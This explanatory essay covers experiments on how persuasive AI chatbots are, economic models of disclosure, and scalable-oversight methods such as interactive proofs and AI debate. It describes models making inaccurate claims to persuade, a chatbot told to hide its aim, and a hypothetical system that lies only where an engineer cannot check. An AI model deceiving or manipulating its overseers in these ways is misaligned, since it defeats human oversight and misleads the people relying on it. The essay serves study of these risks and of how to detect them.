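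Hackenburg and colleagues found that giving models information about the listener made them only slightly more persuasive. The models received the person's initial opinion and reasons, and in some cases their age, politics and other details, which added 0.43 points on average. Some techniques that psychologists recommend, such as moral reframing (presenting a policy in terms of the listener's own values), did worse than a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible.

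Facts were more persuasive than other strategies. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use information, and fewer than 10 under other instructions. Each additional claim was associated with about a 0.3-point increase in persuasion.

Accuracy usually fell. When the newer GPT-4o was instructed to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers also estimated that a system combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. It would make about 22 claims per conversation, nearly 30% of them inaccurate.

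The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. They also did not find that inaccurate claims worked better than accurate ones after adjusting for the total number of claims. The models most likely made false claims because a model trying to produce many facts runs out of good ones. This is only mildly reassuring, because false claims apparently work about as well as true ones. In the 2026 experiments, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate, but as a group the models were more persuasive than the humans.

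### How long the effect lasts

In the 2025 study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained a month after a conversation of about nine minutes.

The 2026 study had a longer follow-up. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited all participants back, typically about ten months after the first two experiments and about five months after the others. The effects on opinion had shrunk substantially for both AI and human persuaders. The researchers also gave people from the donation experiment a new £1 bonus, and could no longer detect any effect of the earlier conversation on how much they gave.

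This follow-up wasn't preregistered, and it tested the effect of very brief contact, so its results may not apply to someone who talks to the same system every day. A persuader that needs only one decision, such as a signature or a vote tomorrow, also doesn't need the effect to last for months.

### Whether persuasion keeps growing with ability

None of these models was vastly more intelligent than its listeners, so the experiments don't show what a far more capable system could do. In 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted that AI would be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. If he is right, a system that surpasses people at most other things may already be far better than they are at persuasion.

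One argument that AI systems will keep getting more persuasive is that the methods shown to help can be taken further. Larger models persuade better than smaller ones with the same post-training, better post-training adds more, and developers have barely begun to combine these methods. Also, some people find an engineer more convincing and others a priest, so a system that could play either part well might persuade more people than a real engineer or priest could. Personal information about listeners has helped models only a little, which is evidence against this, but those models had only a few facts about each listener and a few minutes to use them.

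Yudkowsky argues more generally that if someone can't think of anything that would change their mind, this shows only that they haven't found it. He is right, and his point fits the idea that an observer can't list all of a stronger agent's strategies. But it doesn't follow that a persuasive argument exists. In tic-tac-toe, for example, a player may be unable to think of a winning reply because there isn't one.

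Others expect persuasion to have limits that greater intelligence can't overcome. According to Bocconi University's account of an earlier study, small models could already match humans when each wrote a single message, and larger models seemed to be approaching a ceiling. Those models had no special training in persuasion and couldn't reply to objections. In the 2025 experiments, a conversation with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single message from the same model, so the apparent ceiling depended partly on the format, and another format could raise it again.

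The listener's attention is a harder limit to overcome. At 37 claims in 14 minutes, the AI was making one about every 23 seconds. If the effect grows with the logarithm of the number of claims, so that each doubling adds the same amount, the AI would need about 114 claims, or one every seven seconds, to repeat the gain it made by going from 12 to 37. Few people could follow claims at that rate while also trying to write replies. If volume is the whole explanation for the AI's lead, that lead should stop growing fairly soon, and a more intelligent system would do better only by choosing better claims.

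The trend with computing power also suggests slow growth. At 1.59 points for each tenfold increase, adding another 5.9 points, equal to the AI's lead over the canvassers, would take about 5,000 times as much computing power. This is a poor forecast, however, because post-training has already produced bigger gains without any increase in model size. Among the commercial models, whose developers all used different post-training, the study found no reliable relationship between size and persuasiveness.

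In the 2025 study, people who initially disagreed changed their views more than the average listener, partly because they had further to move. Existing opinions could still be another limit on persuasion, since someone with a firm view may discount whatever they hear. The listeners probably had little at stake on most of these issues, so the results are weaker evidence about someone who has built a career or a friendship around an opinion.

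Exposure limits a persuader's influence in a different way, because people have to take part in a conversation before it can change their minds. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) expects most people to go on consuming little political news even if AI use becomes widespread, and lasting changes in public opinion to remain difficult. Suppose a conversation moves opinions by 12 points, 40% of the effect remains on election day, and a campaign persuades 2% of voters to take part. The average shift across all voters is then

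12 × 0.4 × 0.02 ≈ 0.1 points

Doubling the system's persuasiveness would raise this to only 0.2 points, while getting 20% of voters to take part would raise it to about 1 point even if the system were no more persuasive.

The argument from exposure is convincing about elections, but it applies poorly to someone whose job is to work with a capable system. An engineer who supervises an AI system talks to it every day and has to pay attention to what it tells her. It may also have been right so often that she trusts it more than she would any stranger. The two sides are therefore partly talking about different quantities, the shift in a whole population and the effect on one attentive listener. The strongest evidence of a ceiling on the second is that the AI's lead disappeared when it had to write at human length and speed. This shows that these models had little advantage beyond volume, but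 not that a more capable model would be equally limited.

### Experiments that could decide between them

The most direct test of whether persuasiveness grows with a model's ability would repeat the restricted condition with each new generation of models. If every model has to write about 51 words and wait 92 seconds, it can't win by supplying more text. A steady increase in persuasiveness would then be strong evidence that it grows with ability, especially if the number of claims stayed the same. If new models kept tying with coached debaters while becoming much better at mathematics and programming, the case for a ceiling on persuasiveness would be much stronger.

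Experimenters could also keep the model fixed and vary the number of claims, from about 10 per conversation to well over 100. If attention is the limit, the persuasive effect should level off or even fall as listeners become overloaded. They should count how many claims listeners remember, because listeners can't be persuaded by claims they didn't notice.

Testing commitment would mean paying people to resist persuasion. Listeners could start with £50, argue with either an expert human or an AI about a question they cared about, and lose the money if they changed their answer. This would be a version of the AI-box game with enough players to estimate a success rate and records that others could study. People who think persuasion has a ceiling would expect success to stay rare for both humans and AIs as models improved. If the AI success rate rose while the human rate stayed the same, that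 would count against their view. The experiment should include some listeners whose initial answer is right and some whose answer is wrong, since giving way to a correct argument isn't a failure of resistance.

Measuring the effects of repeated conversations would require a longer study. Some participants would discuss a topic with the system once and others every week for six months, and the researchers would measure their opinions again six months after the last conversation. If the effects accumulated, the decay that Hackenburg and colleagues found would offer regular users little reassurance.

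To measure exposure, researchers would have to offer the conversations to people without paying them to take part. They could invite a random sample of the public and record how many accepted, how long they stayed and how much opinions changed across the whole sample, including people who never replied.

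## What a listener gains by knowing the speaker's aim

AI persuaders seem to win people over mainly by supplying facts, often more than a listener can check. But a listener who knows what the speaker wants can ask why the speaker mentioned those facts and left out others. People do this all the time with car dealers and election candidates. Economists have worked out how far this reasoning can protect someone who knows much less than the speaker. The protection depends mostly on whether she can check the speaker's claims and whether she knows what the speaker is informed about.

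*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most of this theory into two branches. In one, a speaker can withhold information but can't lie, because listeners can verify whatever he reveals. In the other, he can say anything.

### When silence gives the speaker away

Suppose a dealer is selling a used car and has a mechanic's report that scores the car from 0 to 1. All scores are equally likely, and buyers will pay a price equal to the score they expect. The dealer wants the highest price. He can show the report or withhold it, but he can't forge it.

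If buyers assume that a silent dealer's car is average, they will offer him 0.5. Every dealer with a higher score then does better by showing his report, so only the lower half stay silent. Buyers should now expect 0.25 from a silent dealer, which gives every dealer above 0.25 a reason to show his report. The same reasoning lowers the offer to 0.125 and eventually to zero. Economists now call this argument unravelling. Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News*, both published versions of it in 1981. In Milgrom's version, buyers expect any information that a salesman withholds to be unfavourable to his product.

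A buyer can use this result without knowing anything about engines, as long as she assumes the worst about whatever the dealer could have shown her and didn't. This would work just as well against a superintelligence, because a cleverer dealer still couldn't make withholding information look good. But she has to be able to read the report. If an AI system offers her a proof she can't follow, she can't verify its claim any more than she could a bare assertion.

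Showing the report also has to be cheap. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* covers a 1983 model by Robert Verrecchia in which disclosure has a cost. If showing the report costs our dealer 0.1, dealers with scores below 0.2 will keep quiet. Their cars are then worth 0.1 on average, and none of these dealers could get more than that by paying to show the report.

### When the speaker may know nothing

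Unravelling fails if the dealer might not have a report. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, wanted to explain why managers are reluctant to release information, such as earnings forecasts, that would affect their firm's share price but not its future earnings. In his model, a manager sometimes has no information and can't prove it. A manager with bad news can then keep quiet and pass for one with no news.

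In the car example, let p be the probability that a dealer has a report. A dealer without one has to stay silent, and his car is worth 0.5 on average. A dealer with a report shows it if the score is at least t and hides it otherwise, so the cars he hides are worth t/2 on average. The expected value of a silent dealer's car is therefore

[(1 − p) · ½ + p · t · (t/2)] / [(1 − p) + p · t]

A dealer whose score is exactly t must gain nothing either way, so this value has to equal t. Multiplying out gives

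p · t² + 2(1 − p) · t − (1 − p) = 0

and the positive solution is

t = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p))

| Chance that the dealer has a report | He hides scores below | Share of dealers who stay silent | Share of silent dealers who are hiding something |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

Even when buyers are 99% sure that the dealer has a report, dealers can still hide reports on the worst 9% of cars. Buyers who understand this aren't cheated on average, because they pay silent dealers the average value of those dealers' cars. But they still can't tell which of those cars are terrible and which are decent, and a dealer who really has no report gets 0.09 for a car worth 0.5 on average.

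Buyers would be wrong to assume the worst about a silent seller who may have no information, as *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* points out. A penalty for hiding information could lead sellers to disclose more. Suppose buyers can sometimes prove later that a dealer had a report, and he expects to lose 0.1 on average by hiding it. If the probability that he has a report is p = 0.9, he will hide only scores below about 0.15, compared with 0.24 without the penalty.

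*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a listener with two layers of uncertainty, who knows neither the facts nor whether the speaker knows them. If an engineer asks a very capable AI system about a bridge design, the system has probably noticed any flaw, so she should treat its silence as a bad sign. But she can notice its silence only on questions she thought to ask, and in a rich domain the flaw may be of a kind that nobody has thought of.

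### When the speaker can say anything

Cheap talk is economists' term for claims that cost nothing to make and that nobody can check. Suppose a council has to decide how much to spend on repairing a bridge. The repair may need any amount from nothing to £1 million, each equally likely, and only the engineering firm knows the figure. The council wants to spend exactly what the repair needs, but the firm wants it to spend £100,000 more.

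If the council believed the firm's figures, the firm would add £100,000 to all of them. If the council started subtracting £100,000, the firm would add £200,000. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that such a speaker can still convey some information by reporting, in effect, only which of several intervals the truth lies in. Here the most informative arrangement has two intervals, below and above £300,000, and the council spends the middle of whichever one the firm reports, £150,000 or £650,000. If the repair needs exactly £300,000, the firm would like the council to spend £400,000, which is equally far from both amounts. The firm therefore prefers the smaller amount when the repair needs less than £300,000 and the larger when it needs more, so it has no reason to lie about the interval.

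If both sides' losses grow with the square of the error, and b is the firm's bias as a share of the whole range, the largest possible number of intervals is the largest whole number N for which

2N(N − 1) · b < 1

A bias of 1% allows seven intervals, and a bias of 10% allows two. At 25% or more, only one interval is left, so the council learns nothing from what the firm says. A listener also learns nothing from a speaker who always wants more, whatever the facts. If a car dealer can't prove anything he says, a buyer who knows this should ignore his praise.

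The firm's superior knowledge doesn't help it here, because the council learns no more from a firm that knows the cost to the pound than from one that knows only whether the cost is above £300,000. Both sides lose, since both would prefer the council to overspend by £100,000 every time rather than miss by larger amounts in both directions. Knowing the firm's aim keeps the council from overspending on average, but the council still can't get a more precise figure from the firm, because the firm's bias would make that figure unbelievable.

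### A prosecutor and a rational judge

A speaker can do better if he can choose what to investigate and commit to reporting the result honestly. In the main example of Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), a judge has to convict or acquit a defendant. She and the prosecutor both initially think there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty. She wants the right verdict, so she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor always wants a conviction, and she knows it. He chooses what kind of investigation to run, she knows which kind he chose, and the law requires him to report whatever he finds.

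Without an investigation, she would acquit everyone. A perfectly accurate one would lead her to convict 30 defendants in 100. The prosecutor therefore chooses one that always incriminates the guilty but also incriminates a share x of the innocent. After an incriminating result, the probability of guilt is

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7x)

which is at least ½ as long as x is no more than 3/7. In 100 cases, the investigation can then incriminate all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge convicts all 60. She knows that half of them are innocent, but for any one of them the odds are even, so acquitting would be no better.

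The judge reaches the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100, as many as if she had ignored the prosecutor and acquitted everyone. If she believed whatever he told her, she would convict all 100 defendants and be right in only 30 cases. Because she knows his aim and reasons perfectly, she gets 40 more verdicts right than that, but she still falls 30 short of the 100 that an accurate investigation would have allowed.

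The judge can do better by demanding more proof. If she convicts only when guilt is at least 90% likely, the prosecutor can get at most 0.3 / 0.9, or about 33 convictions in 100, and only about three of those defendants will be innocent. Robertson studied a judge who minds a wrongful conviction much more than she values a just verdict. The prosecutor still gained from choosing the investigation, even when her aversion was extreme, but only if he didn't underestimate that aversion. If he designs the investigation to raise the probability of guilt to exactly 50% and she requires 60%, he gets no convictions.

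This suggests that the judge might gain by keeping her standard secret. Suppose the prosecutor thinks she is equally likely to require a 50% or a 90% probability of guilt. If he designs the investigation to reach 50%, he gets 60 convictions half the time and none otherwise, or 30 on average. If he designs it to reach 90%, he gets 33 whatever her standard is, so he chooses the more accurate investigation. Even if she requires only 50%, she is then right in about 97 cases out of 100. A much more capable prosecutor might work out her standard from her past verdicts, and she would then be right in only 70.

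The prosecutor's success also depends on the law that makes him report honestly. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* considers speakers who can sometimes replace an honest report with whatever they like. If the prosecutor secretly rewrites 30% of reports to say that the defendant is guilty, that alone incriminates 21 of the 70 innocent defendants. His investigation can then incriminate only nine more of them if the judge is to keep convicting. He has to make the investigation more accurate, but he still gets his 60 convictions. If he rewrites more than three reports in seven, an incriminated defendant is more likely to be innocent than guilty, and the judge should never convict.

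### Where real listeners fall short

Kamenica (2019) describes the listeners in this theory as people who understand how their information is generated and respond to it rationally. This is a demanding assumption when the speaker is much more capable than the listener.

A listener with unlimited reasoning power could learn from evidence but never from an argument, because she would already have drawn every conclusion that follows from what she knows. The theory assumes such a listener, so it leaves out much of what we mean by out-arguing someone. A real listener has to follow the argument and may miss a mistake. If she judges each step correctly 99% of the time, she has only a 67% chance of judging every step of a 40-step argument correctly. Her chances are worse if the speaker knows where she tends to slip and puts the mistake there.

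The judge and prosecutor also start from the same belief about guilt, and each knows it. A speaker may have more room to persuade a listener who starts from a different belief. Alonso and Câmara's *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* describes a politician who wants a bureaucrat to work harder on a policy. If the two agree at the start about how well the policy is likely to work, no honest test of it will raise the bureaucrat's effort on average, but if they disagree, the politician may be able to design one that does.

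Even a listener who knows exactly what the speaker wants may not know how heavily to discount what she tells him, because that also depends on what else she could have told him. Suppose half of all studies of a useless drug come out in its favour by chance, and a saleswoman shows a doctor ten favourable ones. If only ten studies exist, this is strong evidence that the drug works, because a useless drug would do that well less than once in a thousand tries. If a thousand exist, about 500 would favour even a useless drug, so the ten she shows him are almost no evidence.

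### Labels that say a message came from an AI

Labelling a message as AI-made doesn't seem to make it less persuasive. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) describes a July 2024 experiment in which 1,601 Americans read a message by GPT-4o in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that the author was an expert AI, some that it was a human policy expert, and the rest were told nothing about the author. The messages moved opinions by almost 10 points out of 100, and the labels made no significant difference, although most readers believed the labels.

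The result might have been different in a conversation. That question became more pressing on 2 August 2026, when an article of the EU's AI Act began to require that people be told when they are talking to an AI. In the week before, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) ran the experiment reported in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, in which 1,500 British adults discussed a policy with GPT-5.6 Terra. They instructed the model to persuade participants with facts and to hide that it was doing so. Opinions moved by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent label that people saw before and during the conversation.

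The likely reason is that the label gave participants no new information. Between 98% and 99% of them knew they had talked to a chatbot, with or without the label, and nearly 30% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one. Learning that a speaker is an AI also doesn't show a listener what the AI is trying to do.

### Disclosing the aim

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed a third group the same label along with the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and the order to conceal its purpose. The shift in opinion fell to 6.3 points. This group also argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative, though they weren't noticeably angrier. The estimated effect was in the same direction for all 60 policies, so it didn't depend on a few unusual topics.

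This is the best evidence so far that knowing the speaker's aim helps a listener resist. It doesn't show which part of the disclosure caused the effect, since learning that a chatbot was told to hide its purpose might make anyone wary. The effect might also fade once people have seen many such notices.

Disclosure did much less in a shopping experiment. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were sponsored. With an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first, 22% chose a sponsored book. With a chatbot instructed to promote them, 61% did. A warning and a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book lowered this only to 55.5%, a difference that could easily be chance. The experiment was designed to detect differences of about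 ten points, so it could have missed a real reduction of five or six.

One possible reason is that the chatbot persuaded people largely by putting them off the other books, adding caveats about them or describing them flatly. Readers couldn't learn that from a label on the sponsored book. They also had little reason to resist, because a book picked at random for sponsorship is no worse than the rest.

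In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), investors chose between two funds that tracked the same index but charged different fees. For someone investing 45 units at a time, one fund left 43 × 0.91 = 39.1 units before any growth and the other left 39 × 0.97 = 37.8, so the first was better whatever the market did. Anyone could have checked this with a calculator, but without advice only 64% chose the better fund. The table shows how many chose it after talking to an adviser that was promoting one of the funds.

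| Adviser | Promoting the better fund | Promoting the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with no stated interest | 87% | 34% |
| Chatbot from the investor's bank, with a stated interest | 90% | 35% |
| Another participant on commission, with a stated interest | 80% | 49% |

Telling investors that the bank had a stake made no detectable difference to the chatbot's influence. But they didn't learn which choice would pay the bank, so they couldn't tell which way to correct for the chatbot's bias. A random draw had decided which fund the chatbot promoted, and an investor who couldn't check the fees would have done slightly better by ignoring its advice. Averaged over cases where the chatbot promoted the better fund and cases where it promoted the worse one, about 61% to 63% of those advised by a chatbot chose the better fund.

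### What warnings cost

A listener who becomes harder to persuade also becomes harder to correct. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. The researchers instructed ChatGPT to argue truthfully for the economists' view. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed, and saw a picture of OpenAI's Sam Altman with a politician from that party. This warning reduced the change in their beliefs by 28%. Of those who received it, 22% gave up the mistaken belief completely, compared with 34% of those who did not.

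A vaguer warning, that the model might have some bias which AI companies try to correct, had less effect. This fits the result with the bank's chatbot, because in both cases people reacted little to a bias whose direction they didn't know. The result with the sponsored books fits less well, because the labels did show the direction of the bias.

The participants who resisted stayed engaged, writing and arguing more than people who had seen no warning. But they were defending a mistake, by the economists' standard. The experiment also shows how someone could discredit a truthful speaker by making claims about its motives. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Long, Oyewole and colleagues found a smaller harm of the same kind with public health messages. People who learned at the start that AI had helped to produce a message retained 17% less of its information.

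Whoever writes a disclosure can also get it wrong or lie, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out. They could print their chatbot's aim on a card because they had given it that aim. Nobody can yet do this for a goal that an AI system picked up in training without its developers noticing. A card that quotes the system's instructions might then reassure people who should be worried.

### Refusing to be convinced

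Some listeners protect themselves more simply, by refusing to let arguments they can't check change their minds. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2013) defends this policy from his own experience. As a young man he read Immanuel Velikovsky's books on ancient history and found them obviously correct. Then he found the rebuttals obviously correct, and then the replies to the rebuttals. He stopped going back and forth after reading other cranks, who were nearly as convincing and contradicted one another. He concluded that he couldn't judge arguments in this field and decided to accept what professors of archaeology believe.

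He justifies this with Bayes' rule, which in this case takes the form

odds after hearing the argument = odds before × P(convincing argument | claim is true) / P(convincing argument | claim is false)

Suppose a listener thinks a claim is 10% likely to be true, and the speaker can argue convincingly for 90% of true claims. If he can do the same for only 10% of false ones, a convincing argument should raise her estimate to 50%. If he can do it for 85% of false ones, it should rise only to about 10.5%. So the better a speaker is at defending falsehoods, the less his arguments should move her. A very capable AI system that would argue for either side on request should hardly move her, unless she can check what it says.

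Knowing the speaker's aim helps the listener because the formula depends on what the speaker would have argued if the claim were false. A tax adviser who has to pay any fines herself has little reason to recommend a scheme that won't work, however well she could defend it, so a client who can't follow her reasoning can still take her recommendation seriously.

Alexander trusts his own reasoning on most questions and follows the policy mainly for notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. He admits that only people who don't follow the policy can discover that something basic is wrong. One of his readers brought up *Buck v. Bell*, the 1927 case in which the US Supreme Court upheld compulsory sterilization. By the reader's account, nearly everyone involved had very convincing legal and scientific arguments for it. Only Justice Pierce Butler dissented, and he gave no reasons.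 His dissent looks wise now, but someone who deferred to the experts of the day would have voted with the majority.

A listener also loses more by following the policy as the capability gap grows. She loses very little by ignoring Velikovsky, but she could miss cures by ignoring a system that understands medicine better than any doctor. The arguments she can't check would include most of the ones she couldn't have thought of herself. The policy also protects her only if she formed her existing beliefs independently of the system. If she has asked it about everything for a year, she may be holding firm to opinions it gave her.

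Alexander goes further than his own formula when he refuses to admit any possibility that the other side is right. Under the formula, a claim that was 10% likely before the argument is still 10% likely after it, and that can be enough to act on. Suppose an AI system argues that a dam will fail this winter, and the engineer in charge can't follow its reasoning. She thought there was a 1% chance of failure before, and she still does. If a failure would cost £100 million, the expected loss is £1 million, so she should pay £200,000 for an inspection that would let her prevent it, and arguably should have done so before she heard the argument.

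A speaker who knew that the engineer reasoned this way could try to exploit it by describing a bigger disaster. Philosophers call the extreme version Pascal's Mugging, in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises or threatens something so enormous that even a tiny chance of it seems to justify handing the wallet over. Alexander has never heard a coherent argument against this reasoning, or met anyone who lives by it. The engineer can limit the danger by agreeing only to precautions that would be safe even if the system were lying. She can send her own staff to inspect the dam, but she shouldn't give the system control of the sluice gates.

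## How a weaker judge can check a stronger arguer

Checking an answer often takes much less ability than finding it. An engineer who can't follow an AI system's reasoning about a dam can still check its conclusion by sending someone to inspect the dam. Few people could work out in their heads which two whole numbers above 1 multiply to make 8,633, but most people can confirm on paper that 89 × 97 = 8,633. This check works regardless of how clever the person who supplied the numbers is or what they want.

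Many true claims have no such short confirmation. Proving that a maze has no exit, for example, means showing that every route fails, whereas tracing one route is enough to prove that it has an exit. Complexity theory, which studies how much computation problems need, offers a way around this, which is to let the judge question the arguer. She can then check many more claims than if she only reads what he gives her.

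### A proof by secret shuffling

In mathematics, a graph is a set of points with lines joining some of them, like a map of stations and tracks. Two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the points of one turns it into the other. An arguer can prove that two graphs are isomorphic by supplying the renaming. To prove that they aren't, he seems to need to rule out every renaming, and there are about 2.4 billion billion of them for just 20 points.

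In the 1980s, Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson found a way for a much weaker judge to check this claim. She privately tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs, shuffles the names of its points at random and redraws it. She then shows the arguer the new drawing and asks which graph she started from.

If the graphs aren't isomorphic, the drawing matches only one of them, and an arguer with enough computing power will name the right one every time. If they are isomorphic, each possible drawing is equally likely to have come from either graph, so the drawing contains no information about the coin. Even an arguer with unlimited intelligence then has only a 50% chance of naming the right graph. If he is lying, his chance of guessing right in all 20 rounds is (1/2)^20, or about one in a million.

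The judge learns that the graphs differ without learning how. A person who can't tell two wines apart could test a taster the same way, by pouring each glass where the taster can't see.

This works only because the judge keeps her coin toss private. An arguer who could see the coin would pass every round, even if his claim were false. In some other protocols the judge can reveal each toss after making it, but the arguer still must not know it in advance.

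A judge can also benefit from secretly knowing a few of the answers. Suppose an engineer asks an AI system 100 questions, ten of which she has secretly settled by experiment. If the system lies about 20 of the 100 without knowing which ones she can check, she has about a 90% chance of catching at least one lie. But the chance drops to zero if the system can tell which questions she has settled and lies only about the others. A more capable system is more likely to be able to tell, for example by noticing which experiments she could have afforded.

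### Checking a sum too long to add up

In 1992, Adi Shamir published a proof of a more general theorem, IP = PSPACE, that two classes of questions are the same. PSPACE is the huge class of questions that a computer can answer using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, however long it takes. It includes questions about perfect play in any board game with a similar limit on its length. IP is the class of questions on which an arguer with unlimited computing power can convince a judge who has only a modest amount of time, while a liar has almost no chance of deceiving her.

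One technique behind the proof lets a judge check a sum with far too many terms to add up. For example, an arguer might claim that the values of f(x, y) = 3xy + x + 2, when x and y are each 0 or 1, add up to 14. The four values are 2, 2, 3 and 6, so the true total is 13. The judge asks him to add up over y alone, leaving x as a variable. The true answer is the line 5x + 4, which gives 4 when x is 0 and 9 when x is 1. Those add up to 13 and would expose him, so he has to supply a line whose values add up to 14, such as 6x + 4.

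The judge now picks a random number for x, say 7. The arguer's false line crosses the true one at most once, so he is almost certainly committed to a false value, here 46 instead of 39. She asks him to justify 46 by giving f(7, y) as a line in y. The line's values at 0 and 1 must add up to 46, but those of the true line, 21y + 9, add up to 39, so he has to lie again. She then picks a random y and works out f herself at that one point. She catches him unless his line and the true one cross there.

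She could have just added the four terms when there were two variables. A formula with 60 variables has about a billion billion terms, but she needs only 60 rounds to check the sum. If she picks each number from a billion possibilities, a liar's chance of going undetected with a formula of this kind is at most 60 in a billion.

The theorem assumes a precisely stated question and a judge who follows the procedure without mistakes. The technique also requires her to evaluate the formula at values such as x = 7, which makes no sense for many human judgements. If x records whether a contract has a penalty clause, a lawyer can say whether the contract is fair when x is 0 or 1, but not when x is 7. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) extends proofs by a single arguer to some computations that consult an outside source of judgements. A better-known approach adds a second arguer.

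### Two arguers instead of one

In debate, two equally capable arguers take opposite sides before a judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train AI systems on tasks too hard for people to judge directly. The arguers take turns making short statements, and the judge rewards whichever gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, the judge doesn't have to find the flaw in a false argument, because the opponent gains by pointing it out.

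One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,499 primes below a million, which is one too many. She also has to say how many there are in each half of the range. The true counts are 41,538 below 500,000 and 36,960 above it. Alice's two counts must add up to her false total, so at least one of them is wrong, and Bob points to a wrong one. Alice then has to do the same for that half, and so on. After about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. Doubling the range would add only one round.

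Irving and colleagues put the general case in a formula. Let H be the judge's rule, which takes a question q and the debaters' statements and returns yes or no. Alice can win if

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = yes

Alice can win the debate if there is an opening statement x₀ such that, for every reply x₁ Bob could make, she has a further statement x₂, and so on until the judge says yes. With no statements, the judge can settle only the questions she could answer alone. If Alice makes one statement, the judge can also settle questions whose answers have a short proof, such as what the factors of 8,633 are. If the number of statements can grow with the length of the question, a debate can settle any question in PSPACE.

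A single arguer can achieve the same under Shamir's theorem, but in a debate the judge doesn't need coin tosses or private information. The debate theorem assumes that both sides play perfectly, which might take unlimited computing power, and that the judge applies her rule without error. Irving and colleagues treat the result as an analogy and worry that real judges would believe whatever they want to hear, or wouldn't understand even the single inference that a debate comes down to.

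They also ran a small experiment in which two programs argued over whether a handwritten digit was, say, a 4 or a 9. The judge was an image classifier that saw only the pixels the programs revealed, which they could not falsify. With six random pixels, the classifier identified 59.4% of digits correctly. When an honest program and a liar took turns choosing the six pixels, and the liar had to name a digit at the start, the honest program won 88.9% of the time. It won only 74.4% when the liar could change its answer along the way, so a judge should make both sides commit to an answer early.

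### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Bob could refute Alice's prime count because he could count the primes in each half himself. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras, deals with a harder case called the obfuscated-argument problem. Here, Alice breaks a false claim into many parts, only one of which is wrong, and neither debater can work out which.

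Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is really the product of two 300-digit primes. She splits the possible divisors up to its square root into 100 ranges and claims that each range contains no divisor. Exactly one of these claims is false. Bob knows that the number isn't prime, because a quick test can show this without finding a divisor. But finding the divisor would take an ordinary computer far too long, so he can't tell which claim is false. If he picks one at random, the judge will side with Alice 99 times out of 100.

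Here the judge could run the quick test herself, but she may have no such test for other questions. A physicist knows that a 500-page design for a perpetual-motion machine must contain a mistake, but he might not find it before the debate ends. If the judge then requires him to point to the mistake, the inventor wins. If she accepts his word that there is one, a debater could defeat any long argument, even a sound one, by claiming that it contains a mistake.

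The same three researchers had dealt with part of the problem in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). Their protocols let the debater with the right answer win with little more work than finding that answer takes, and the number of human judgements stays fixed as the computation grows. In the simplest case, both debaters know a procedure for reaching the answer. Alice writes out the result of every step, Bob runs the same procedure until he gets a different result, and the judge checks that step. If a model drafted a very long contract, for example, a person might need to read only a few sentences of it.

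That makes long computations manageable, but it doesn't help the physicist, who has no procedure that would find the mistake. In prover-estimator debate, Bob instead gives a probability that each part is true, and no longer has to pick out the false one. Alice then has to argue that one of his probabilities is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part. In the example, Bob can say 99% for each of the 100 ranges, which is right on average. Alice can't locate the divisor either, so she can't give a better probability for any particular range and gains nothing from the obfuscation.

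This protection also limits honest arguers, because the guarantee covers only arguments whose conclusions would still hold if Bob's estimates were slightly off. Suppose Alice has a sound argument with 100 steps, all of them necessary. If Bob gives each step a 99% probability and treats them as independent, her conclusion comes out at 0.99^100, or about 37%. She would need an argument less sensitive to small errors, such as one with several separate lines of evidence, and some true conclusions may have no such argument.

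### Human and AI judges in practice

Most early experiments on debate gave the debaters a text that the judge couldn't see. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) review the results in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. In two studies from 2022, short debates didn't help people answer reading questions. In studies from 2023 and 2024, debate did better than consultancy, in which one arguer speaks alone. But a 2024 study found that when there was no hidden text, judges often did just as well by answering the question directly. So some of the early success probably came from debaters quoting useful passages, which doesn't require the judge to follow reasoning beyond her own.

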